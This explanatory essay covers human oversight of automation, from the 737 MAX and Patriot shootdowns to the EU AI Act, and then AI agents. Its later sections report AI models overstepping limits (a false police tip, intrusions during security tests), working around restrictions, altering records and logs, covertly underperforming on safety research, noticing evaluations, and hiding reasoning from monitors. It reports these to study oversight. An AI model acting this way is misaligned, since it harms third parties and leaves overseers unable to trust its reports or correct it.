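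Boeing's safety case relied on pilots to respond quickly, and federal guidelines assumed they would do so within four seconds. But the House Transportation Committee (2020) found that one of Boeing's own test pilots had needed more than 10 seconds in a simulator and called the result "catastrophic". Aviation Week's *Boeing Aware Of Pilot-Response Issues During MAX Certification, Report Finds* explains that the four-second figure helped put the failure in a less severe category, and so helped determine how much protection the design needed.

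On the flight before the Lion Air crash, a different crew had the same fault in the same aircraft, switched off the tail motor and landed safely. But one crew's success is not enough to support a safety case.

According to Leeham News' *FAA recertifies Boeing 737 MAX*, MCAS now switches itself off if the sensors disagree, and it can no longer move the tail so far that the pilots lose control. The time-to-harm test therefore has to cover mistakes by the automatic function as well. An unnecessary reactor shutdown is expensive but safe, whereas pilots have very little time to respond to an unnecessary dive.

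### Giving an agent's supervisor more time

People who use AI agents can apply the same test. Each of these controls either limits the harm or changes one of the times in the test:

| Control | Example | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Limited permissions | The agent can read the customer database but not change it | Prevents the harm |
| Sandbox | The agent works on a copy of the website | Keeps mistakes in the copy until someone publishes the result |
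| Spending cap | The agent's payment card stops working after $50 a day | Limits each day's loss |
| Staged release | A change reaches 1% of customers on the first day | Delays most of the harm |
| Rollback | The system keeps the previous version | Makes the harm reversible for as long as that version exists |
| Stop control | One button cuts off the agent's access and cancels its scheduled jobs | Shortens the time to act |

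Permissions, sandboxes and caps work even if nobody is watching and, unlike the classifier in Claude Code, don't depend on recognising a dangerous action. But a cap has to cover the total. An agent with a $50 cap per purchase and no daily cap can still spend $50,000 in 1,000 purchases.

Staged release and rollback give people more time, but someone still has to notice the problem. Suppose a change to an online shop loses one order in 1,000, and the first 1% of customers to get the change place 200 orders on the trial day. The trial has only an 18% chance of losing even one order, so a first day with no lost orders is weak evidence that the change is safe.

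A stop control works best when stopping is always safe, as it is for the crane driver. If an agent is halfway through moving customer records, a sudden stop could leave both the old and new systems incomplete, so the control should finish or reverse the current step before stopping the agent. Staff also need to know when to use the control. The SEC criticised Knight for not giving its technicians clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system.

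The 737 MAX is a reason to be cautious about automatic rollback. If one faulty monitor can trigger it, the software may keep undoing good changes while the staff keep restoring them. Pausing the agent is usually a safer automatic response, because a mistaken pause only delays the work.

### A deletion with and without a backup

Suppose a company asks an agent to free up storage space, and the agent deletes a folder of 12,000 customer contracts at 100 files a second. Three hours later an employee can't find a contract. She spends 20 minutes working out what happened and would need 10 minutes to restore the folder.

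| | No backup | System keeps deleted files for 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| Time until the loss is irreversible | None for the first file, 2 minutes for the last | 30 days |
| Time to detect, decide and act | 3.5 hours | 3.5 hours |
| Contracts lost | 12,000 | None |

Closer supervision would help little, because someone who watched the agent throughout and pressed the stop button after 30 seconds would still lose 3,000 contracts. With the backup, the employee can respond slowly without losing any contracts.

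The backup has to be out of the agent's reach, because an agent trying to free up space might well empty the folder of deleted files next. Someone should also test beforehand that the files can be restored. If the company instead relies on a nightly copy, it will lose any contracts added since the last one.

How long the company keeps deleted files should depend on how long a loss could go unnoticed. Thirty days is plenty for a folder that people open every day. But if people open a folder only once a year, when contracts come up for renewal, deleted files could be gone for good before anyone looks for them.

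### Messages, leaks and payments

Backups can't help with actions whose effects are outside the company's control. In *Task-State Governance*, Yang, Pu and colleagues (2026) built an interface for agents that operate ordinary applications. It marks each action as reversible, irreversible or compensatable, meaning that a later action can at least partly make up for it.

Whether an action should be labeled reversible often depends on other people. A shop may refund a mistaken payment, but a fraudster won't. Sending a correction doesn't make the recipient of a wrong message forget the original. If an agent leaks a password, the owner can change it, but a patient can't change a leaked medical history.

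Yang and colleagues had 37 people use this interface and an ordinary chat interface with recorded runs of an agent. With the new interface, people felt more able to recover from mistakes and trusted the agent more, although the agent's results were the same. The labels could help people decide where to take care, but the experiment measured people's impressions, not how many mistakes they reversed. A wrong label could cause harm, since a user who believes she can undo a payment has less reason to check it.

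Safeguards against irreversible actions have to be in place before the agent acts. A company can let an agent write only to approved addresses, cap its total payments, and keep private records away from any agent that can post on the public internet. It can also hold outgoing email for ten minutes, but this helps only if someone checks the outbox in that time. If the user will be away for forty minutes, the agent should save the email as a draft.

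## Authority, responsibility and the law

Someone has to decide how much an agent may spend, which addresses it may write to and when it must save an email as a draft instead of sending it. If those limits are too loose, someone also has to take responsibility for the damage. Organisations often blame whoever was supervising at the time. That is fair only if the supervisor could control what happened, and a person in the loop can't always do so.

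### From presence to control

Meaningful human control is the standard that a person must have enough understanding, time and power over a system to answer for what it does. The phrase comes from the debate over autonomous weapons, where the campaign group Article 36 made it a principle. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, observed that policy-makers and designers lacked a detailed theory of what it meant. They rejected mere presence as a test, because someone who pushes a button by reflex whenever a light comes on is in the loop but controls very little. They proposed two conditions instead:

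- **Tracking:** the system responds to the relevant moral reasons of the relevant people, and to the facts that bear on those reasons. If the reasons or facts were different, it would behave differently.
- **Tracing:** at least one person who designs or uses the system understands what it can do, and also understands that others may rightly hold her responsible for its effects.

A system can perform well without tracking the right thing. In one example, a program learned to tell photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies by looking for snow in the background. It answered correctly until someone showed it a husky in the snow, which it classified as a wolf.

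Tracing allows control to be exercised before the harm occurs. A drunk driver may be unable to control the car at the moment of a crash, but is responsible for having chosen to drink. Similarly, a commander might keep meaningful control over a weapon that picks its own targets if she understands it and sends it only where it will behave as she intends. A "responsibility gap" arises if the programmers know the weapon's limits but assume that commanders will allow for them, while the commanders accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon. Nobody then both understands the weapon and accepts responsibility for its use, as the tracing condition requires.

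The weak point of this account is the word "relevant", because people who disagree about whose reasons a system should follow will also disagree about whether it is under meaningful control. Control also doesn't guarantee a good outcome. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that a commander who knowingly uses a weapon for an unlawful attack may have full control of it.

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, ask what one particular overseer needs in order to reduce risk:

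- Causal power: she can change what the system does or what follows from it. A broken stop button gives her none.
- Knowledge: she knows enough about the situation to tell when to act and how.
- Self-control: she can choose an action and carry it out. Someone whose job is so dull that her mind can't help wandering lacks this.
- Fitting intentions: she wants to reduce the risk. A manager who has to hire the best candidates and also check the hiring software for unfairness may have conflicting aims.

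Sterz and colleagues argue that a person who meets the first three conditions is morally responsible, and that she is effective if she also has fitting intentions. So an overseer who lacks the necessary knowledge is not morally responsible for failing to prevent a harm, even if preventing it is part of her job description.

People's own sense of responsibility seems to follow a similar pattern. *Don't blame me* (2026) reports an experiment in which overseers who had no meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable than those who had one, and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and a drone crash.

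### The Patriot shootdowns

The US Army's Patriot missile system severely tests the human veto. In semi-automatic mode, Patriot fires only if an operator authorises it. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it, and the operator can still abort the missile in flight. John Hawley, an Army psychologist who had studied Patriot since the late 1970s, writes in *Patriot Wars* (2017) that the automatic mode came from Safeguard, a system for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works lower down, where it is much easier to mistake one object for another.

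During the invasion of Iraq in March 2003, a British Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) concludes that the device that should have identified the aircraft as friendly had a fault the airmen didn't know about. As the Tornado began to descend, the computer of a Patriot missile battery classified it as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar. The computer's criteria were very broad because they covered such missiles from all over the world, not only those Iraq might have. The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide, and they fired, killing both airmen. If the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

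Commanders then wanted a second look before any launch, so they told the batteries to keep their launchers on standby while leaving the system in automatic mode. In April, interference made the radar show a ballistic missile that didn't exist. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." According to Hawley, the director meant only to prepare for a launch, and either didn't know or had forgotten that the batteries were in automatic mode. The first available launcher fired. Its missile searched for the non-existent target, found an American F-18 and killed the pilot.

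In both cases, people could have prevented the launch and had no wish to shoot down a friendly aircraft. They lacked knowledge, another of Sterz and colleagues' conditions. The crew that fired on the Tornado saw the symbol for an incoming missile. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, and they had not received the codes for a second identification system that all coalition aircraft used. In the other case, the tactical director didn't realise that the safeguard had made "ready" an order to fire.

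The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US defence secretary, judged Patriot's missile defence a substantial success overall. Nine of the system's eleven engagements were against real ballistic missiles, and these were all the missiles that threatened the areas it defended. But coalition aircraft made some 41,000 flights over the same period, more than 4,000 for each enemy missile. The board thought that a largely automatic protocol, run by operators the Army had trained to trust the software, suited a heavy missile attack but not these conditions, and it recommended more operator control.

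Hawley's evidence suggests that this would help only if crews were better prepared. He writes that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is "a de facto fully automated system". The Army had reduced crews' training and experience after the 1991 Gulf War.

The two cases also differed in who took the blame. US investigators found no negligence by the crew that shot down the Tornado and disciplined no one, according to the American Forces Press Service (2004). After the F-18 case, an Army board recommended a formal reprimand for the tactical director because the board thought there was enough evidence after launch to abort the missile. If the board was right, the director had the knowledge that responsibility requires. Hawley calls the board's finding hindsight bias and says the crews did what the Army had taught them.

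*Machine Failing* (2024) looks further back, to the procurement officials and contractors who shaped the software without enough contact with the soldiers who would use it. In 1992 Hawley wrote a paper warning about the Army's plans for automatic mode. His experience fits the responsibility gap, because he understood the system's limits but couldn't decide how the Army used it, while the people who could decide trusted it too much.

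### Weapons policy

Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023, sets American policy on autonomous weapons. It requires the weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not require a person to approve each attack. A weapon that can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator generally needs approval from senior officials before development and again before use. Exceptions include supervised weapons that defend bases and vehicles against sudden or overwhelming attacks.

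"Judgment" is broader than "control", because a commander can exercise judgment in deciding where to send a weapon and then have no part in its individual strikes. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven would accept this arrangement in principle, but only if she understood the weapon well enough. The directive calls for testing and training, but the word "appropriate" leaves open how much judgment is enough. According to Hawley, nobody had clearly defined an earlier requirement for "positive human control", and officials considered it met by little more than "a warm body at the system's control station".

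The wording of the Pentagon's definitions of autonomous weapons is still in dispute. In July 2026, Tan (2026) argued in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* for updating them instead of replacing them. A Senate panel has approved rules on AI and autonomous weapons (Arms Control Association, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, 2026), although a panel's approval doesn't make them law. The Pentagon is preparing to use more of these weapons. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command in October, and *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reported on 2 December that an internal memo had set deadlines for it.

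Governments have discussed autonomous weapons at the United Nations since 2014, under a treaty on conventional weapons. Their expert group works by consensus, so a single country can block an agreement. In December 2024 the General Assembly voted 166 to 3 for further talks, and the Secretary-General had already called for a binding treaty by 2026. The expert group's mandate ran until a review conference in November 2026, but the talks had produced no treaty by then. A draft that the group discussed in 2025 referred to "context-appropriate human judgement and control". This combines the two rival terms, judgement and control, but like the American directive it doesn't specify how much of either is required.

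### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" AI, which includes many systems used in hiring, credit scoring, education and policing. The Act doesn't cover military systems. The table paraphrases Article 14's clauses. A provider is the company that develops a system or puts its name on it, and a deployer is the organisation that uses it.

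| Clause | Requirement |
|---|---|
| 14(1) | The provider must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use |
| 14(2) | Oversight must aim to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including risks from foreseeable misuse |
| 14(3) | Oversight must suit the system's risks, autonomy and setting. The provider builds the measures in, specifies measures for the deployer to carry out, or does both |
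| 14(4)(a) | Overseers must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits and watch for anomalies |
| 14(4)(b) | They must be able to stay aware of automation bias |
| 14(4)(c) | They must be able to interpret the output correctly |
| 14(4)(d) | They must be able to decide against using the system, or to disregard, override or reverse its output |
| 14(4)(e) | They must be able to interrupt the system with a stop button or similar procedure that leaves it in a safe state |
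| 14(5) | If a system identifies people remotely from biometric data, two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it. Laws on policing, migration, border control and asylum can waive this |

Article 14 was due to apply from August 2026. Amendments known as the Digital Omnibus have postponed it to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses the Act lists, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that EU safety rules already cover.

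Four of the clauses closely match two of Sterz and colleagues' conditions, with (a) and (c) covering knowledge and (d) and (e) covering causal power. Self-control gets less attention, mainly in clause (b), which requires only that overseers be able to stay aware of automation bias. The students in Skitka's flight experiment knew their computer aid could fail, but nearly all of them still followed some of its wrong instructions.

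Article 14 contains almost nothing about intentions or working conditions. Article 26 requires deployers to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. Even so, a company could give a recruiter an excellent display, a course and an override button, then expect her to review 400 applicants a day. It is unclear whether that counts as "effective" oversight, because Article 14 doesn't set the share of errors an overseer must catch. Only Article 14(5) specifies how many people must check a result.

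Whether Article 14 covers an AI agent depends on what the agent does. It probably covers an agent that ranks job applicants, but probably not one that tidies a user's folders.

### Article 22 of the GDPR

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. A refused loan is a typical example. Such decisions are allowed if a contract makes them necessary, if a law authorises them or if the person explicitly consents. If the decision relies on a contract or consent, the person can still demand human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

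The word "solely" in Article 22 creates an incentive to add a person who changes nothing. To prevent this, European data-protection regulators have advised that token review doesn't count, and that the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on the score. Having a bank employee sign off on whatever the score implies therefore doesn't necessarily take the case outside Article 22.

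### The criticism of oversight rules

Ben Green's 2022 paper *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* examined 41 such policies from around the world. Green argued that people mostly can't do what these policies expect of them, so the policies fail to protect the public and also legitimise flawed systems. An agency can answer complaints about an inaccurate or unfair program by pointing out that an official makes the final decision. It then has less reason to ask whether it should use the program at all.

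Green wanted to reverse the burden of proof, so that before adopting a program, an agency would have to justify using it and show evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public could then review and reject the plan. This seems right for a government risk score, which changes slowly enough to test. It is harder to apply to a general-purpose agent, because the model may change every few months and every user uses it differently. An agency could still plant errors to test whether its own staff catch them.

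Oversight rules can also shift blame. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish compared the human operator to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. In a "moral crumple zone", the person nearest a failure takes the blame despite having had little power to prevent it, which protects the technology and the company behind it.

The Tempe crash partly fits this description. Prosecutors decided in 2019 that Uber was not criminally liable, while the operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. She deserved some of the blame because she was distracted by her phone, but she arguably absorbed too much of it, since Uber had relied on her to handle emergencies and supervised its operators poorly.

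Fear of blame can weaken oversight. Sterz and colleagues point out that an overseer who has to file a report whenever she overrides the system may stop overriding it if she doubts she could justify the decision. A fairer rule would also require reports for a sample of her approvals.

### Reasons to keep a person even without better decisions

Some arguments for having a human decide hold even if a program is more accurate than any official and human review only adds mistakes, but these arguments support different arrangements.

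One argument for human decision-makers appeals to dignity. Some critics of autonomous weapons, including the Holy See, hold that no machine, however advanced, should control whether a human being lives or dies. It is plausible that someone facing prison or the loss of a child's custody similarly has a claim to be considered by a person who understands what that loss would mean. The main objection is that a judge who is less accurate than the program will wrongly imprison more people, which also fails to respect their dignity. A judge who signs the program's recommendation without reading the file doesn't give them that consideration either. The argument therefore justifies a proper hearing in grave cases, even if decisions become somewhat less accurate, but it doesn't justify having a person quickly sign off on every case.

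Contestability requires a person who will hear objections and can change the result, but that person needn't take part in the original decision. Suppose a program decides 10,000 benefit claims and wrongly refuses 300. Half of those 300 people appeal, along with 200 who were correctly refused. An official who spends 20 minutes on each of the 350 appeals needs about 117 hours. In the same time, she could spend only 42 seconds on each of the 10,000 claims. But the 150 people who were wrongly refused and didn't appeal get no help, and they may be the least able to deal with forms and deadlines. An appeals system therefore also needs someone to check a random sample of refusals.

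The argument from accountability is that people affected by a decision should be able to get an explanation from someone who had the power to arrange things differently. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) applies this argument to agents, using the example of a research-group leader whose agent handles dozens of messages an hour. Approving each reply would defeat the purpose of having the agent. Instead, she can set rules in advance, such as keeping unpublished work confidential, and specify when the agent must consult her. Afterwards, she inspects the agent's record and revises the rules.

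Under this arrangement, she owes an explanation to anyone the agent harms, even if she was not at fault, because she had an earlier opportunity to take precautions. Baum and colleagues call this strict moral answerability. They also distinguish several ways such an arrangement can fail. For instance, she may have written a bad rule, the agent may have broken a good one, or she may have missed the problem when she inspected the record. Where to look for responsibility depends on which failure occurred.

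This fits the tracing condition, because control comes from decisions made before the harm. It could also create a new crumple zone if a user has to answer for rules the agent's developer gave her no reliable way to enforce.

### Sharing the duty

Two proposals from 2026 would give other people a share of the work. In *The Oversight Fallacy*, Passi and Singh (2026) argue that overseeing an agent has four components: knowledge of what the system can and can't do, observation of what it is doing, control over how it works, and timely intervention when it fails, which depends on the other three. Developers of the agents they observed tended to provide means of intervention and some control, but neglected knowledge and observation. One reason is that a confirmation prompt is easier to build than a usable account of what an agent has done.

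In one study, scientists tested agents in a biology laboratory. One task was to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and off. The agent should have calculated averages for each fly and then combined them. Instead, it used one fly to represent the whole group, and because that fly happened to be close to the average, the answer passed the test. The scientists discovered the shortcut only when they reviewed the agent's steps. A pause button wouldn't have helped, because nothing in the result gave them a reason to press it.

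Passi and Singh therefore assign duties to two groups besides users. Developers should explain what each control does and let users click on part of a result to see the steps that produced it. Organisations that deploy agents should make sure they can access the records of any incident, decide in advance what counts as one, and name the people who can halt an agent or withdraw its passwords. Those people need time and training. The fieldwork shows why such duties might help, but it didn't test whether organisations that adopt them catch more errors.

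Gaube and colleagues divide oversight into at least three layers, according to what each can change:

| Layer | What people do | Example from a hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time | Correct or stop single outputs before they do harm | A radiologist corrects an AI-written report on one patient |
| Systemic | Look for patterns over many cases, then change the system, the task or the organisation | A developer notices that the system's accuracy is drifting and retrains it |
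| Compliance | Enforce laws and contracts | A compliance officer uses patients' reports to require retraining |

The Patriot cases show why one layer isn't enough. A crew with one minute could hold fire, but it couldn't narrow the criteria that led the system to classify a descending aircraft as a missile, which someone reviewing the system before the war could have done. Hawley mentions anecdotal reports of near misses in automatic mode during the 1991 war, the sort of evidence a systemic layer is meant to collect.

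Sharing the duty could diffuse responsibility, as it did in the teams of coding agents, which did best with a single safety lead and a written specification. People differ from coding agents, but an organisation with three layers of oversight would still be wise to write down, for each serious failure it can foresee, which one person has to act and what that person is allowed to stop.

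## How AI agents differ from earlier automation

An organisation can name a person to deal with each serious failure only if it can foresee the failures. Airlines and nuclear plants often can, because their machines do a limited number of things and engineers have studied how each one goes wrong. Much of what those industries learned about oversight depends on five assumptions:

- The machine has a fixed function with known limits. An autopilot may hold the wrong altitude, but it won't email the passengers.
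- Its behaviour stays the same until someone certifies a new version.
- The supervisor has a display that doesn't depend on the controller. An altimeter keeps working when the autopilot fails.
- The supervisor understands the task at least as well as the machine does.
- Failures are accidents. A valve that sticks doesn't then look for another way to leak.

### Functions nobody can list

On 18 July 2026, Anthropic was running a test in which its model Claude Haiku 4.5 visited random web pages, made up an example task for each and carried it out. One page, about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia, had a police form for tips. The model invented a sighting and submitted it. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), Anthropic said it had forbidden the model to buy anything, log in, open an account, give personal data or send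 anything destructive, "but the instructions did not rule out form submissions".

A list of prohibited actions covers only those its writer thought of. Mitchell and colleagues argue that this is unavoidable because developers build agents to work without step-by-step instructions, so nobody can list every sequence of actions in advance. Tests have the same weakness. In September 2026 Anthropic admitted that its pre-release checks had given no warning of serious misbehaviour in security exercises. It had never tried an exercise that both had no permitted solution and gave mixed signals about whether the environment was real.

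A list of what the agent may do is easier to get right. An agent that can submit forms on only three named sites can't send the police a false tip. But each such limit removes some of the flexibility that made the agent worth using.

### Behaviour that varies between runs and versions

Certification relies on the machine in service behaving like the one inspectors tested, but an AI agent may behave differently from one run to the next. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 went beyond the permitted scope in 9 of 43 runs of a British government security evaluation, and affected real people and organisations. If that is the true rate, a single trial run has a 79% chance of staying within scope, and there is about a 10% chance that ten runs would all do so.

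Versions differ even more widely. In a simulated exercise modelled on real incidents, Anthropic found that Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for its successor, Mythos 5.1. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a set of notes on an Anthropic model report, gives a failure rate of 25.0% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 0.8% for Mythos Preview. These are improvements, but changes this large make a supervisor's experience with one version a poor guide to how the next will behave.

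The test itself can also affect the result. In 96% of runs of one pre-release test, the reasoning of Claude Mythos 5.2 included the question of whether it was being evaluated, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). Volkswagen engineers deliberately wrote software for diesel cars that detected emissions tests and cut pollution during them, but an agent can notice that a task looks like a test without being programmed to do so. This makes good test results less reassuring, though it doesn't prove that a model behaves better in tests than elsewhere.

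### A display the agent writes itself

An oven's thermometer measures the heat independently of the thermostat, but much of what an AI agent's supervisor sees is text the agent wrote, such as a progress message or a reason for a command. That text can contain the same mistakes as the agent's work.

The value of an agent's report of success depends on how much more likely the agent is to make it when the work is right than when it is wrong. Suppose an agent's work is right 90% of the time, and the agent reports success on 99% of the right work and 80% of the wrong work. A report of success then raises the supervisor's confidence in the work only from 90% to about 92%. A separate test that passes 99% of the right work but only 20% of the wrong work would raise it from 90% to about 98%.

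In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had broken into outside organisations' systems during security exercises. Claude had been told it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. Claude's written reasoning regularly described the real internet as a simulation, so Anthropic at first described the incidents as closer to operational failures. In September the company wrote that Claude's statements had been too weak a basis for such confident claims about what the model believed. An automatic monitor that read the model's reasoning would have made a similar mistake. When Anthropic tested the monitor on the most serious incident, it concluded from the reasoning that the surroundings were simulated and that no real harm was occurring.

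A chain of thought is text in which a model works through a problem before it answers or acts. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) described it as a unique but possibly fragile opportunity for oversight. Early in 2026, OpenAI still found its models' reasoning "generally interpretable and easy to monitor".

The position had changed by December, when the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research body, reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening. The accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), adds that some are weakening faster than the institute expected.

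One of the institute's tests measured how hard a mathematics problem a model could solve without writing down any working. 凤凰网 reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while earlier models could solve only those that would take the student up to about 6 minutes. A monitor that reads a model's working cannot check reasoning that the model does not write down.

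Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when researchers told them to, but they struggled to do so over tens of thousands of words. The institute has no figures for how often anything similar happens in ordinary use. It still considers monitoring useful, especially where misbehaviour would need long reasoning or be hard to hide.

The trend will probably continue. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Wang, Low and colleagues, 2026), a study from OpenAI, examines its causes. Models that predict text better also reason better without writing, so this ability grows as models improve generally. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can increase a model's control over what its reasoning contains. The researchers acknowledge that both measures, reasoning without writing and control over the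 reasoning, are imperfect proxies for how well a monitor would do.

### A checker with the same blind spots

Since people can't read everything an agent produces, developers often have another model check it. This works best if the two models make different mistakes. Let a and b be the shares of false claims that each model wrongly accepts, and ρ the correlation between their errors. The share that both accept is

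ab + ρ√[a(1 − a) · b(1 − b)]

If two models each accept 10% of false claims and their errors are independent, both accept only 1% of false claims. If their errors have a correlation of 0.25, both accept about 3.3%. If they always err on the same claims, both accept 10%, and the second model catches none of the false claims the first one accepts.

A correlation of 0.25 between two models' errors is realistic. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) tested pairs of models on the same fixed claims and found that 13.3% of the false ones were accepted by both models. Replacing the models' answers with probes, which are small programs that read a model's internal activity, reduced this figure to 9.1%, but only because the probes were more accurate. The probes' errors were at least as correlated, at 0.28 compared with 0.25 for the answers. The correlation may be higher when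 one model checks what another has written.

Using a more capable model as the checker doesn't necessarily help. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors overlap more among accurate models, and among models that share a developer or an underlying design. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that models' mistakes become more similar as their capabilities increase. As models improve, they make fewer mistakes, but the checker would also make a larger share of those that remain.

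A checker can have high overall accuracy and still miss most of an agent's errors. Suppose an agent gives 1,000 answers, 50 of them wrong, and the checker accepts all the right answers and 40 of the wrong ones. The checker is 96% accurate, yet it has accepted 80% of the errors. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) therefore recommends measuring how often a checker accepts the errors that the agent actually makes.

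The same study advises giving the checker evidence that the agent didn't use. This may matter more than which company made the checker's model. If an agent quotes an outdated price from last year's catalogue and the checker consults the same catalogue, they will agree on the wrong price. Even a copy of the agent's model could find the error by looking at the shop's current page.

### Work the supervisor couldn't do

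An airline captain can fly without the autopilot, and a radiologist can read a scan without software, but the developer who shipped a feature in Go couldn't judge the code. Mitchell and colleagues point out that experts also rely too much on AI, especially just outside their own field. People then fall back on visible signs, such as fluent writing or the presence of citations.

More time won't help a supervisor who doesn't know what to look for, but some results are much easier to check than to produce. Someone who couldn't write a school timetable can still see whether it puts a teacher in two rooms at once. But it may not be clear whether a program is secure, or whether a contract will hold up in court, until someone attacks the program or sues. In these cases, a few passing checks can make a supervisor more confident even though they are weak evidence that the work is sound.

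Researchers hope to close the gap by giving the human judge help from AI. A second model might point out flaws, or two models might argue for opposite answers while she judges, which is called debate. Debate makes her task easier only if a true answer is easier to defend to someone with her knowledge than a false one is, because otherwise the more persuasive model wins.

Doctors in one trial did better when they were shown a traffic-light signal based on other models' ratings. This is encouraging, but they could have diagnosed many of the cases unaided. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* describes a judging system that inspects an agent's intermediate work as well as the final result. On 55 software tasks, the system did better than an ordinary model judge and was as reliable as human evaluation.

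Human evaluation is the wrong standard for work that people can't evaluate, though. Researchers can partly get around this by having non-experts judge work in a field where experts know the answers. If an AI assistant helps the non-experts do nearly as well as the experts, the assistance works for that gap in knowledge. This wouldn't show whether it also works when the agent's knowledge exceeds any expert's. Models increasingly make the same errors, which is a reason to doubt that it would, because a judge who trusts two models when they agree will accept every false claim that both models wrongly rate as true.

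### Failures that adapt to the safeguard

A warehouse robot stopped by a locked door waits or reports a fault. An AI agent that meets an obstacle may try something else, and users generally want it to, because an agent that gave up at the first failed test would be of little use for programming.

The same habit causes trouble when the obstacle is there for a reason. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes cases such as a model submitting a sensitive form on a real website and reaching data that should have required a fee. Anthropic considers the real-world impact minimal. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that most of the behaviours were what Anthropic calls "persistence": when Claude can't complete a task as given, it "works around a restriction instead of stopping".

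A barrier gives less protection against an agent that keeps trying. If a barrier stops 95% of unwanted actions, an agent that tries once has a 5% chance of getting through. If it makes 20 different attempts, each with the same chance, the chance that at least one succeeds is 64%. With a limit of three attempts, it is 14%. Claude Code returns to manual approval after three blocks in a row. This rule is useful even if each block was correct, because it ends the series of attempts.

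In these cases Claude was still pursuing its assigned task, but in other failures a model acts against its instructions for reasons of its own. Anthropic has published case studies in which agents altered records, hid a change to code or mislabelled a transcript. These show that such failures can happen, but not how often. *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks* (Mowshowitz, 2026) discusses evidence that OpenAI's model underperformed at safety research without revealing it. Such underperformance would be particularly hard to catch, because a supervisor who receives mediocre work will usually assume the task was difficult.

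Engineers calculate the safety of a reactor or aircraft from how often its parts fail. The calculation assumes that a weak safeguard doesn't make the part it covers more likely to fail. Developers can't assume this about an AI agent.

### What supervisors of older machines lacked

Software agents also make some kinds of oversight much easier. Developers can keep a record of every action, not just the instrument readings that someone decided to store. After the security incidents, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts. A first scan looked for signs of internet access, and Claude then reviewed the 9.2 million it flagged. A person reviewing one flagged transcript per minute, 2,000 hours a year, would have needed more than 75 years. The search found the four known incidents and no others as serious.

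An earlier search of about 141,000 transcripts had missed one of the four because it didn't include the right records. A record also helps only if someone looks at it in time. Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) reports that the false tip to the Philadelphia police stayed in Anthropic's logs for 72 days before the company found it. The agent also must not be able to change the record. 凤凰网 reports that OpenAI's agents have tried to alter their own logs, although METR, an outside evaluator, found no evidence that any had successfully tampered with the reasoning.

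Investigators can also replay an agent's run from any point with one thing changed, which no accident investigator can do with a crash. Anthropic added a reminder of the task's limits to the Mythos 5 transcript, near points where the model had taken harmful actions. The model stopped in 90% of replays when the reminder was the last thing it had read, but in only 40% when the reminder came three turns earlier. This suggests repeating important limits just before a risky step, instead of relying on instructions from the start of a long job. The method isn't perfect, because the model still sees its earlier misbehaviour and the outside world's responses are simulated.

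Because AI agents can be copied, an agent's judgment can also be compared with that of a fresh copy. Anthropic showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 each piece of evidence from the incident separately, and they judged 79% of the pieces to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the model had clearly said so about only 1%. The copies had the same abilities but had not spent hours on a plan. A fresh copy may therefore be a useful reviewer when the problem comes from an agent's commitment to its plan, but not when it comes from the model itself.

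A supervisor can also question an agent in plain language, but the answers depend on how she asks. Mythos 5 acknowledged possible real-world harm in 13% of its answers to an ordinary question, and in 27% when the question described the answer as a private note that no operator would read. Questioning an agent is useful for finding things to investigate, but it isn't a reliable way to settle them.

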